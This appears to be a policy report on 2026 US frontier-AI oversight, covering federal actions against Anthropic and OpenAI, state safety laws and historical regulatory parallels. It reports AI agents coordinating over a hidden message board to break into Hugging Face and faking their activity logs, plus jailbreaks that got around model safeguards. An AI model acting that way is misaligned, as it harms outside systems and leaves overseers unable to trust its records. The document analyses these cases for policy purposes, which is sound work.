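Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, though many press reports described them as a wait before public release. The order never defines those partners and sets no limit on how long they may have a model to themselves. Because the test is classified, a developer has to ask the government whether its model is covered, as the law firm Latham & Watkins advised its clients.

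The order was a narrow defense against extinction. Its test measures skill at hacking, which would help a misaligned model escape, but not whether a model tends to resist control or could help someone make a pathogen. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, still presents the test as a basis for a mandatory system, since any such system needs a way to tell when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. The test could serve that purpose for hacking, but officials would have to build similar tests for the other dangers.

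### The action against Anthropic

Ten days later, on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring it from giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a license. Fable 5 was the company's newest public model, and Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed for a limited set of customers. According to News Times (2026), which carried Bloomberg's account of the letter, Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. He cited laws on technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, but gave no reason for the restriction.

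Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026). It couldn't check every user's nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the government's action the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

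Officials may have wanted this result, which would mean the department used a law about foreigners to keep a product from Americans. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who told Axios that the administration had already tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to hold the models back. The official wanted Fable locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses.

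The immediate cause was a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had used one to make Fable find software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

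Anthropic also argued that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new frontier releases. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but it was right that the government needed to decide how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify withdrawing a model. Otherwise, officials could justify withdrawing almost any model.

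Lutnick lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June, he let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). DW reported that the partners were a small group of American cybersecurity firms. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June and that Anthropic had restored Fable worldwide by the next day.

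In return, Anthropic agreed to look actively for security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with officials on procedures for releasing future models. It also gave the government early access to those models and set aside computing power for joint research. A new filter blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of attempts, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged it "extraordinarily strong". So the intervention improved safety, whatever its motive. But Lutnick's letter let Commerce bring back the license requirement "should circumstances change", as quoted in another Spencer Fane analysis, without setting criteria for doing so.

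### GPT-5.6 and the secret framework

Observers wondered at first whether the government was singling out Anthropic. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) concludes that it was not, because two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. OpenAI had not planned to restrict the model, according to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*. Sam Altman called the change "bad news", and the company said such a process should not become "the long-term default", as the risk consultancy RANE (2026) reported.

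| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
| Government's method | A license requirement, backed by criminal penalties | A request |
| Timing | After release | Before release |
| Who had access meanwhile | Nobody at first, then selected American firms for Mythos 5 | A small group of partners whose names OpenAI shared with the government |
| Length | 12 June to 1 July | 26 June until the government approved a broad launch, reported on 8 July |

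The administration treated OpenAI more gently than Anthropic, but not necessarily out of favoritism. Anthropic had reportedly refused an earlier request to wait, while OpenAI agreed to one. An impartial regulator might also have used force only against the company that refused.

The approval of GPT-5.6 also raises doubts about what the review could detect. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and it gave more detail in August. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, from the model family the government had cleared two weeks earlier, and the other was an unreleased research prototype. The attack happened during OpenAI's own evaluations, which a review timed to a product's release might never have examined.

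On 4 August, officials met leading AI companies at the White House and presented the review framework that the June order had called for, but did not publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieced together its contents from sources and press reports. The framework reportedly covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, that are "state-of-the-art" and pose national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that neither term had a clear definition.

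The company would reportedly keep the model in a high-security environment during the 30-day review and limit its own employees' access to it. This matters for loss of control because it would restrict internal use, which many proposals don't cover. But officials asked for models as close to launch as possible, so a company could still use one internally for months before the review began.

Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework. Some observers noted that this could help companies trying to catch up with the leaders, since they would face fewer hurdles. Others argued that it could hurt makers of open models by pushing customers towards government-approved closed models. The exclusion also applies to the Chinese open models that worry US officials, though the administration could hardly have reviewed those before release, because their developers don't answer to it.

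### How a voluntary review came to work like pre-approval

The June order did not require anyone to take part, but participation became compulsory in practice because of what companies could expect to happen if they refused. No official announced this change.

Suppose that delaying a launch at the government's request would cost a developer $500 million, and a forced withdrawal after launch would cost $2 billion because customers would already have built the model into their products. The developer does better to wait if it thinks refusal carries more than a 25% chance of a forced withdrawal. Before 12 June, a developer might have put that chance near zero. Afterwards, a polite request from the White House was enough to delay a launch.

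Once companies behave this way, the government has most of the powers of a licensing agency. It can decide which models to examine, who gets them early and when the public may use them. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes this case, arguing that the administration's steps together amounted to a licensing system, though no single step created one. The center is a left-leaning research group that wants Congress to regulate frontier AI.

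Unlike a licensing statute, the 2026 system did not make it illegal to release a model without approval. A company could have released one anyway, and if the Commerce Department had acted, a judge might have sided with the company. The system worked because no leading developer wanted to test this, so it could fail the first time one did. A company with nothing to lose from export controls, such as one that had already published its weights, would also have little reason to wait for approval.

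### Why critics on both sides objected

Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market research group, usually opposes AI regulation. He accused the administration of secretly "concocting" a licensing system more arbitrary and burdensome than anything Biden had done. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, objected that the framework was the rulebook for protecting the public, not a "handshake deal with tech companies," and could not work if only companies knew what was in it. The two groups disagree about how much to regulate AI, but most of their complaints would apply to any regulator that worked this way.

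Companies could not know what they had to do to get approval. In June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that nobody knew the requirements, including the administration. Keeping the test secret has some justification, since publishing exactly how the NSA measures hacking skill might help attackers or let developers train their models to do badly on it. But the government could still publish the level of danger that would block a release, who decides and how long they may take. By October it had not published these rules, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Adam Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress analysis, so the two pieces are not independent, but Nolan's reporting supports them on the secrecy.

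Companies also had no proper way to appeal. The order creates no enforceable rights, and the 2018 export statute exempts decisions made under it from the ordinary court review of agency action. A company can still sue on the grounds that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded the statute, but the lawsuit could take far longer than the company can keep a commercial product on hold. On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked the administration how a company could challenge a restriction, which legal powers officials meant to use, and how they would tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger.

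The legal basis was also doubtful. Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop a mandatory permit system that no statute supported. Export controls have a statute behind them, but applying them to a model that customers use remotely was new. In a June letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), the Office of Rep. Liccardo called this "a significant new application" that raised questions for the whole industry. Commerce and Anthropic settled the matter, so no judge had to answer those questions.

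The history between the government and the company made all this worse. When an official withdraws a model without giving reasons, the public has to trust the official's judgment, which is hard when the same administration has spent months fighting the company in court. Transformer, which thinks dangerous models probably do need government oversight, could not tell whether safety or dislike of Anthropic had motivated the directive. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Publishing the reasons would have helped settle the question and, if they were good, would also have protected the government.

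The critics disagreed about the remedy. Representative Lori Trahan wanted a civilian agency to do the work, "where it can be seen and questioned". Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process grounded in statute. Opponents of regulation saw the summer's events as a warning about how officials use such power. RANE saw a threat to American innovation that could let Chinese rivals win. The five senators had a similar worry, that customers who can't rely on American models may turn to Chinese ones that Washington can't switch off.

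### The White House accord

On 29 September the administration tried something close to the opposite approach. The White House accord applied to six companies at once, and Trump published the text the same day. Its signatories committed themselves to four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well aligned it is, both in training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and are meant to keep models from hacking systems in unintended ways.
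2. A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

On paper, the accord deals with loss of control much better than the June order. It covers alignment as well as hacking skill, and it starts during training, when it would have covered the Hugging Face agents. It divides responsibility in a similar way to banks, so that the people who take a risk are not the only ones who check it. But it lets the companies decide what counts as an adequate control and how much risk is acceptable. Rugaber and colleagues point out that some of the companies were already doing part of this or had promised to.

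The accord also had no penalty for breaking it and no one to enforce it. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it and about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". If a company fired its auditor, even a diligent overseer could do little more than complain in public. A company that falsely claimed to have an auditor could face a federal case for deceiving its customers, but one that openly abandoned its promise would not face such a case.

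The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. If those standards limited the pace of development, the president's signature would not protect the companies from antitrust suits, but the formal procedure in the Defense Production Act could.

The accord's promises are voluntary, but one sentence, quoted by Rugaber and colleagues, allows that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps" in law. The signatories can interpret that sentence as they like. Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The sentence could still help a future sponsor of such a law, because a company that has agreed to outside audits will find it awkward to argue that a law requiring them is unworkable. The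 company could still object to the penalties or to who picks the auditor.

By the autumn, the government had a list of safety measures it could not enforce. It could stop a release, but that power was not tied to any of the measures. An official could try to use that power to back them, by threatening export controls against a company that dropped its auditor. That would give the accord some force, but only by the same improvised method critics had objected to in June.

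### A strong state or an arbitrary one?

The events of 12 June are evidence that AI companies are not too powerful to regulate. Anthropic was one of the most valuable companies in the world, and by its own account hundreds of millions of people used its model. It obeyed the government's order within hours, even though it disagreed with the order, thought the evidence was weak and had many experts on its side. OpenAI then gave up a planned launch without receiving an order. The government was able to act despite the companies' money and technical expertise, and officials did not have to win an argument about AI first.

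This is strong evidence that the executive branch can interrupt a release, but much weaker evidence that it can regulate frontier AI. Lutnick's department showed that it could keep a product off the market for 19 days by sending a letter. Making development safe requires people who can examine models during training, standards for judging them, and the persistence to keep checking for years. The clearance of GPT-5.6 gives little reason for confidence that the department can do this.

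The industry also had influence when officials were writing general rules. EY reports that the administration shelved an earlier draft of the June order after White House officials and companies raised concerns about innovation. Press accounts cited by Just Security say that officials also cut the planned review from 90 days to 30, and that this was critical to overcoming the industry's skepticism. The order told agencies to design the framework "with AI developers" and mentioned no one else. This doesn't meet Daniel Carpenter's test for capture, which would first require showing that 90 days served the public better than 30. But it moved policy in the direction the industry wanted in the few weeks before the action against Anthropic.

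A competing interpretation is that the administration acts out of favoritism and grievance. Just Security describes a "Chokepoint State", in which officials control access to something valuable and use it to reward allies, punish enemies and set rules. On this view, leading companies may gain from the system even though it restricts them, because they become "trusted partners" and smaller rivals do not. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who gives one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the other, or who holds back a product that competes with a company his family has invested in.

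Those examples are hypothetical, and the evidence that officials acted out of grievance is suggestive at best. The strongest evidence is Anthropic's claim that GPT-5.5 could do the same thing that got Fable withdrawn. If that is right, the government removed one company's model and left an equally capable one on sale. But officials may just have been careless, acting on the report they had without testing other companies' models. They also restricted GPT-5.6, and they lifted the controls once Anthropic had blocked the technique, both of which count against pure spite. It is plausible that officials were truly worried about hacking, had no procedure for handling it, and were more willing to use force against a company they already distrusted.

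Unlike regulatory capture, which benefits industry, rule by grievance serves what the president or his officials want, and a company can lose heavily under it. It also needs a different remedy, because keeping lobbyists away from officials would not stop an official from punishing a critic.

But each can strengthen the other. When a regulator publishes its criteria, a company can get approval by meeting them, and it can sue if the regulator refuses anyway. When approval depends on an official's discretion, the company has more reason to hire the official's friends, donate to the president's causes and keep its criticism to itself. The largest companies can best afford this, so a government that can frighten any one of them may still end up with rules that suit most of them. A company that fears retaliation may also hesitate to tell officials how dangerous its own model is.

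## Have the states regulated where Washington has not?

California, New York and Illinois have published rules for frontier developers, but none of their frontier laws lets an official block a dangerous model. Federal officials could take a model off the market in the summer of 2026, but had published no rule for when they would. Legislators in California and New York had at first passed stricter bills. The fate of those bills is a good test of the industry's influence, because anyone can compare the texts from before and after the lobbying.

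### Three bills and what they lost

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its co-sponsors included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. It would also have required them to hire an outside auditor every year, report safety incidents within 72 hours and be able to shut down their models.

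Some programmers feared that the bill's shutdown requirement would end the free sharing of models. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee replied in its analysis that developers needed a "kill switch" only for models they controlled. It called the bill's requirements "not onerous" because they largely matched what developers already claimed to do.

OpenAI, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz fought the bill anyway. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that eight of California's members of Congress also wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom, calling the dangers "hypothetical". By then legislators had dropped a proposed regulator and most penalties for violations that had not yet caused harm. Newsom vetoed the amended bill in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", according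 to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

A year later Newsom signed Senator Scott Wiener's SB 53, which also picks out models by size, so his objection to size can't fully explain the veto. The two bills differ more in what they require of developers. SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, and it creates no new liability for harm, as Wiener's office pointed out. Advocates had wanted compulsory audits, but these did not survive in California or New York, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also narrowed the protection for whistleblowers. The San Francisco Public Press found that lawmakers had weakened the duty to report hacking too. Under the enacted law, a developer must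 report the theft of its model only if the theft leads to death or injury, so the report could come months later or too late.

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that was stricter than California's SB 53. It barred large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul responded with a proposal "nearly verbatim" to the California law, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says she reportedly threatened to veto the bill if legislators refused. The two sides compromised, and she signed the bill in December on the understanding that legislators would amend it.

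The final text, which Hochul signed in March 2026, does not ban unreasonably dangerous releases. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. But the sponsors won a shorter deadline for incident reports than California's, and broad power for the state's Department of Financial Services to write further rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

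| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Vetoed in September 2024 | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 |
| Models covered | Trained with over 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million | Trained with over 10^26 operations; strictest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million | Same as SB 53 |
| Main duties | Reasonable care, shutdown ability, yearly audits, incident reports within 72 hours | A published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days | A published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours, disclosure of owners |
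| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training; 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million; $3 million for repeat violations |
| Supporters | AI safety groups | AI safety groups, Anthropic | AI safety groups |
| Opponents | OpenAI, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, trade associations | OpenAI, trade associations | Technology companies and trade associations, mainly before the amendments |
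| Lost on the way | A new regulator, most penalties before harm, then the whole bill | Audits, wider whistleblower protection, some reports of hacking | The ban on unreasonably dangerous releases, fines ten times as high |

SB 53 allows much smaller penalties than SB 1047 would have. If a developer had spent $1 billion on computing for a model, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. SB 53 allows at most $1 million, which a company with $10 billion in annual revenue earns in less than an hour.

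The outcome looks most like weak regulatory capture, since even the diluted laws are better for the public than none. All three bills moved towards what the industry wanted, and there is some evidence that its efforts were a cause. Andrews, writing for a privacy professionals' association, attributes the changes in New York to the conflict between pressure from the technology industry and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. But Hochul gave her own reason, that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Governors may also want to keep a valuable industry in their state even if nobody lobbies them.

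The companies' success in California also helped them in New York. Once SB 53 existed, Hochul could offer it as an alternative, so the companies did not have to win each concession again.

### Would the lost provisions have helped?

OpenAI's accidental attack on Hugging Face gives a rough way to judge how much the missing provisions mattered. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. Around 1,200 agents found a hidden message board that other agents were using, and about 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local. Some of the agents faked parts of their activity logs.

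The kill switch would probably have made little difference, because a company can't usefully switch off a model when it doesn't know the model is doing anything wrong. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test.

Losing SB 1047's wider duty to report near misses mattered more. The bill would have required a report when a model acted without a user's request and this demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. Wiener believes the attack would have met this test, and he is probably right. OpenAI noticed irregular activity in May, well before the attack became public in July. If that activity had also met the test, the state would have heard about it within three days and could have asked questions before the agents reached Hugging Face.

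SB 53 counts most incidents only after a death, an injury or a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to provoke such behavior. Jonathan Snow, an official at California's emergency services office, told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". A lawyer might argue that the faked logs should have counted because the evaluation was testing hacking skill, not deception.

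This is a serious weakness in a law against catastrophic risk, because people can learn much less from near misses if the law applies only after someone is injured.

Audits would probably have helped too. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the attack, but only on terms that OpenAI accepted. They looked at 18 days of activity and agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked. An auditor with a right of access under state law could have asked about other days and about the safeguards. But SB 1047's audits would have started in 2026, and an auditor who visited in January might easily have missed a flaw that agents discovered in June.

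The duty of reasonable care and New York's ban on unreasonably dangerous releases addressed the central problem most directly. Under SB 53 a developer decides how much risk is acceptable, while either of those provisions would have let a court disagree. The ban would not have covered the Hugging Face incident, because the danger came from internal testing, not a release. The duty of care might have, since a court could have asked whether it was reasonable to remove the models' filters and rely on a single barrier to contain them. The lost provisions would not have guaranteed that OpenAI behaved differently, but they would have required much more than paperwork.

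### What the laws have done so far

Developers have published the frameworks that SB 53 requires, but their quality varies. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls xAI's framework "barebones", with only cursory and general descriptions of how the company limits risk. He sees no realistic way for California to demand more, because the law mostly specifies which subjects a framework must address.

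The Midas Project, a watchdog group, says that OpenAI promised to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control, but did not do so for its recent Astra models. In *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reports that this may have broken SB 53, which requires a developer to follow its own framework. If the group is right, SB 53 lets the state enforce a promise that OpenAI made voluntarily.

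But this also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that commits to detailed tests can break the law by skipping one, so it is legally safer to commit only to "appropriate" tests. KQED cites a Future of Life Institute finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development at certain danger points. Nobody has shown that SB 53 caused this, and competition alone could explain it. Minimum standards would remove the incentive to promise less, because a vague framework would also break the law.

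Outsiders know very little about incident reports. Developers send them to the emergency services office, which does not have to publish them individually. Its first anonymized summary is due in January 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. At the end of September, he said his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*). The state appears to have imposed no fines under SB 53 by then. The law was only nine months old, so the lack of fines doesn't show that the state is unwilling to enforce it, but legislators in other states have little evidence yet that the law changes what companies do.

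The laws may also be covering fewer of the models they were meant for. California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold at 10^26 operations, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below it. Critics of SB 1047 had warned that a fixed threshold could miss such models, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported. Newsom's objection to regulating models by size therefore looks stronger now, even though he signed a law with the same fault. California can fix it more easily than most states because SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year.

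### New state laws in 2026

Illinois became the third state with a frontier safety law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July. The law uses nearly the same definitions and penalties as New York's but adds a yearly independent audit of large developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that auditors must be competent, avoid conflicts of interest and publish their reports. Companies must also give employees an anonymous way to report dangers, with monthly updates on the status of their reports.

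The audits don't begin until January 2028. Bullock doubts that they will work well even then, because companies will pay their own auditors and the law gives no agency clear power to set detailed standards.

California then made rules for auditors. On 9 September, Newsom signed SB 813, which sets criteria for independent organizations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a public registry. From 2029, only auditors in the registry may carry out the audits the law covers, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). But SB 53 still doesn't require frontier developers to hire anyone to check their compliance.

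OpenAI supported both bills. In August it had also asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A company that has just caused an embarrassing accident has good reason to look cooperative, and rules for auditors cost it little until a law makes it hire one. Still, OpenAI's support made it harder for other companies to call such rules unworkable.

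Later in September, Newsom went further and ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier (LAist, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). Hochul soon suggested that New York might need a kill switch too (Edwards, 2026, *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI*). By late November she had promised to make AI regulation a main topic of her next annual address (Wilson, 2026, *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*). Both governors had resisted strict bills before AI agents started breaking into other companies' computers. Lobbying can delay regulation, but it may lose its effect once the danger looks real.

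### Attempts to displace state laws

The most ambitious attempt to stop the states came in the 2025 federal budget bill. In May the House passed a version that would have barred states from enforcing laws on AI models and automated decisions for ten years, without putting federal safety rules in their place. In an open letter, *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, Gonzalez, Hester and other legislators from seven states objected that it would block laws on election deepfakes and discrimination, as well as any attempt to hold AI companies liable for a catastrophe.

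In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, a margin that overstates the opposition to preemption. Supporters had tried to save the ban by shortening it to five years, and when that deal collapsed, even Ted Cruz, its leading champion, voted to remove it. The vote shows that senators would not defend a ban that offered nothing in return. Many of them could still accept preemption as part of a federal safety law, as later federal drafts proposed.

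President Trump then tried to act without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and he threatened to withhold some of their federal broadband money. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the order's stated aim as a "minimally burdensome national standard" instead of "50 discordant" ones. The order also called for a federal statute to override state AI laws, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety and data centers but not for frontier safety.

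The order could not cancel any state law by itself, because only Congress can override state laws, as KQED's *Trump’s AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates* explains. The task force would have to persuade a judge that a state law violated the Constitution or conflicted with existing federal law. The threat of a lawsuit can still discourage a legislator, especially in a small state that can't easily afford one, but it did not stop the largest states. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order, and Illinois and California passed their new laws the following year.

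Companies themselves can also sue states. In July 2026, xAI challenged a Minnesota law against AI tools that create fake nude images, arguing that it violated the First Amendment. The judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The company appealed. The ruling is very little help in predicting whether a frontier safety law would survive, because it concerned fake nudes and rested largely on xAI's delay.

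### Should states be doing this at all?

Critics of state regulation usually object that a company would have to follow 50 different sets of rules. Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer argued in Lawfare that a patchwork of state laws could slow American developers while they compete with China. The Business Software Alliance similarly complained that California's audit laws would add a separate state system while national and international standards were still developing.

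So far the burden on frontier developers looks light. California, New York and Illinois use the same computing threshold and revenue test, so a developer can write one framework for all three. It can also meet every reporting deadline by meeting the shortest. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine think the three laws have in effect created a national standard. OpenAI has endorsed this route, which it calls "reverse federalism". Audits could add to the burden, since an auditor who satisfies Illinois might not qualify for California's registry, and a company might then have to pay two auditors.

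Supporters of state action often say that states can test a policy before the whole country adopts it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) presents SB 53 this way, as a source of evidence about AI's risks that can inform later laws. Bullock notes that parts of the federal Great American AI Act copy SB 53 almost word for word. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the conservative-leaning American Enterprise Institute also argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start.

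But states can't learn much by comparing their rules if the rules are identical. Illinois legislators followed California's definitions closely, and they finished their bill in June, a month before OpenAI disclosed the attack that exposed the gap in California's law. Illinois's audit requirement is the most useful experiment because no other state has one. A few such differences are probably worth the extra cost, at least until someone knows which rules work.

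A state can fine a company that does business there, but it can't control exports, negotiate with China or see most classified intelligence. Bullock argues that the federal government has far more capacity to write and run complicated rules, and he questions how closely New York's financial regulator could supervise software companies in California. States also have few people who can judge a frontier model. Such experts are scarce, and AI companies want to hire them too. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined California's emergency services office and another has joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on it, has since joined OpenAI.

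State laws also face a democratic objection, because legislators from California, New York and Illinois, where about a fifth of Americans live, are setting rules for models used across the country. Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, two of the members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that they did not regret their opposition. Khanna still thinks the federal government, rather than the states, should regulate AI.

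He is probably right about where the strongest rules belong, but in 2024 the practical alternative to SB 1047 was no binding rules. A former OpenAI employee estimates that the veto set state AI policy back by about two years, and Congress passed no law of its own in that time. People who think only Washington can regulate AI well have a good reason to want a federal law, but not to cancel state laws before there is one.

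All three state frontier AI laws let a developer comply by meeting a federal standard that the state accepts as substantially equivalent. Illinois also requires that the federal standard mandate outside audits at least as rigorous as its own.

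## Has the United States brought powerful industries under safety law before?

Congress has not yet written the federal AI standard that state laws leave room for, but it has written safety standards for other dangerous industries, sometimes within months of a disaster and sometimes after decades of argument. Nuclear power, medicines, aviation, tobacco and social media are useful comparisons because in each case the federal government received a credible warning and someone powerful had reasons to resist it.

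### Nuclear power

The United States has regulated its nuclear industry from the start. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a virtual government monopoly of the technology, according to *The Formative Years of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-62*, a history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors today. In 1954, Congress let private companies build reactors, but only with a license. Everyone already knew the hazard from the atomic bomb, and there was no private reactor industry yet to resist the rules.

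The weakness was in the regulator, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which the 1954 act required both to encourage nuclear power and to police its safety. According to the NRC's *Our History*, the AEC was supposed to protect the public without "excessive requirements" that would hold the industry back. Congress had its own overseer, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, but it mostly promoted the technology too. Newsweek reports that Senator Elissa Slotkin wants to copy that committee for AI.

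In 1957 a study for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) estimated that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. That year Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limited the total payout after an accident to $560 million, with the government covering most of it. Companies had been unwilling to build reactors without such a limit. The act reduced their exposure to the cost of the worst accidents just as officials were learning how bad those could be. A later update to the study put the worst case at about 45,000 deaths, and the AEC kept it from the public until 1973.

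In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) opened hearings on the emergency systems that flood an overheating reactor with water. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group of outside experts, argued that the systems might not work. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission*, an account of the dispute, quotes the group's Daniel Ford, who was surprised by how many people in government laboratories disagreed with the AEC's official position. The AEC set new requirements for the systems in December 1973, but by then its critics had the advantage in the dispute.

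In October 1974, 17 years after the first estimate, President Gerald Ford signed a law that made the new NRC responsible for nuclear safety and gave research to a separate agency (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). Safety was only one of the reasons for the reform. Supporters of nuclear power wanted the split as much as its critics did, and the oil embargo of 1973 had made energy research urgent. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) presented the bill partly as a way to manage the government's work more efficiently.

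The Nuclear Regulatory Commission survived attempts to dismantle it in the early 1980s. Since then, many critics have accused it of regulating too strictly, making reactors so slow and expensive to build that utilities burned coal instead. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months.

### Medicines

In 1937, 105 Americans died after taking elixir sulfanilamide, an antibiotic that a Tennessee company had dissolved in a toxic chemical related to antifreeze. *The Role of the Food and Drug Administration in Drug Development* traces the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 to the public outcry. Under that law, a company had to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. But if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object within 60 days, the company could start selling the drug.

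An application to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe, reached the FDA in September 1960. Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had just joined the agency, reviewed it. She did not trust the company's safety data and pushed for more, according to Global Health NOW. Each time she found the application incomplete, the 60-day review period started again. The company gave up after doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. Thalidomide caused more than 10,000 of them worldwide. Even so, about 20,000 American patients had already taken the drug in an unregulated trial, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*.

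Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee had been pushing a bill to control the drug industry and lower prices, but he didn't have the votes. Newspapers told Kelsey's story in July 1962, and by October Congress had passed a heavily revised version of the bill. *Orphans in the Market* points out that most of the provisions on price competition had been removed. The drug companies largely kept their prices, although they lost on safety.

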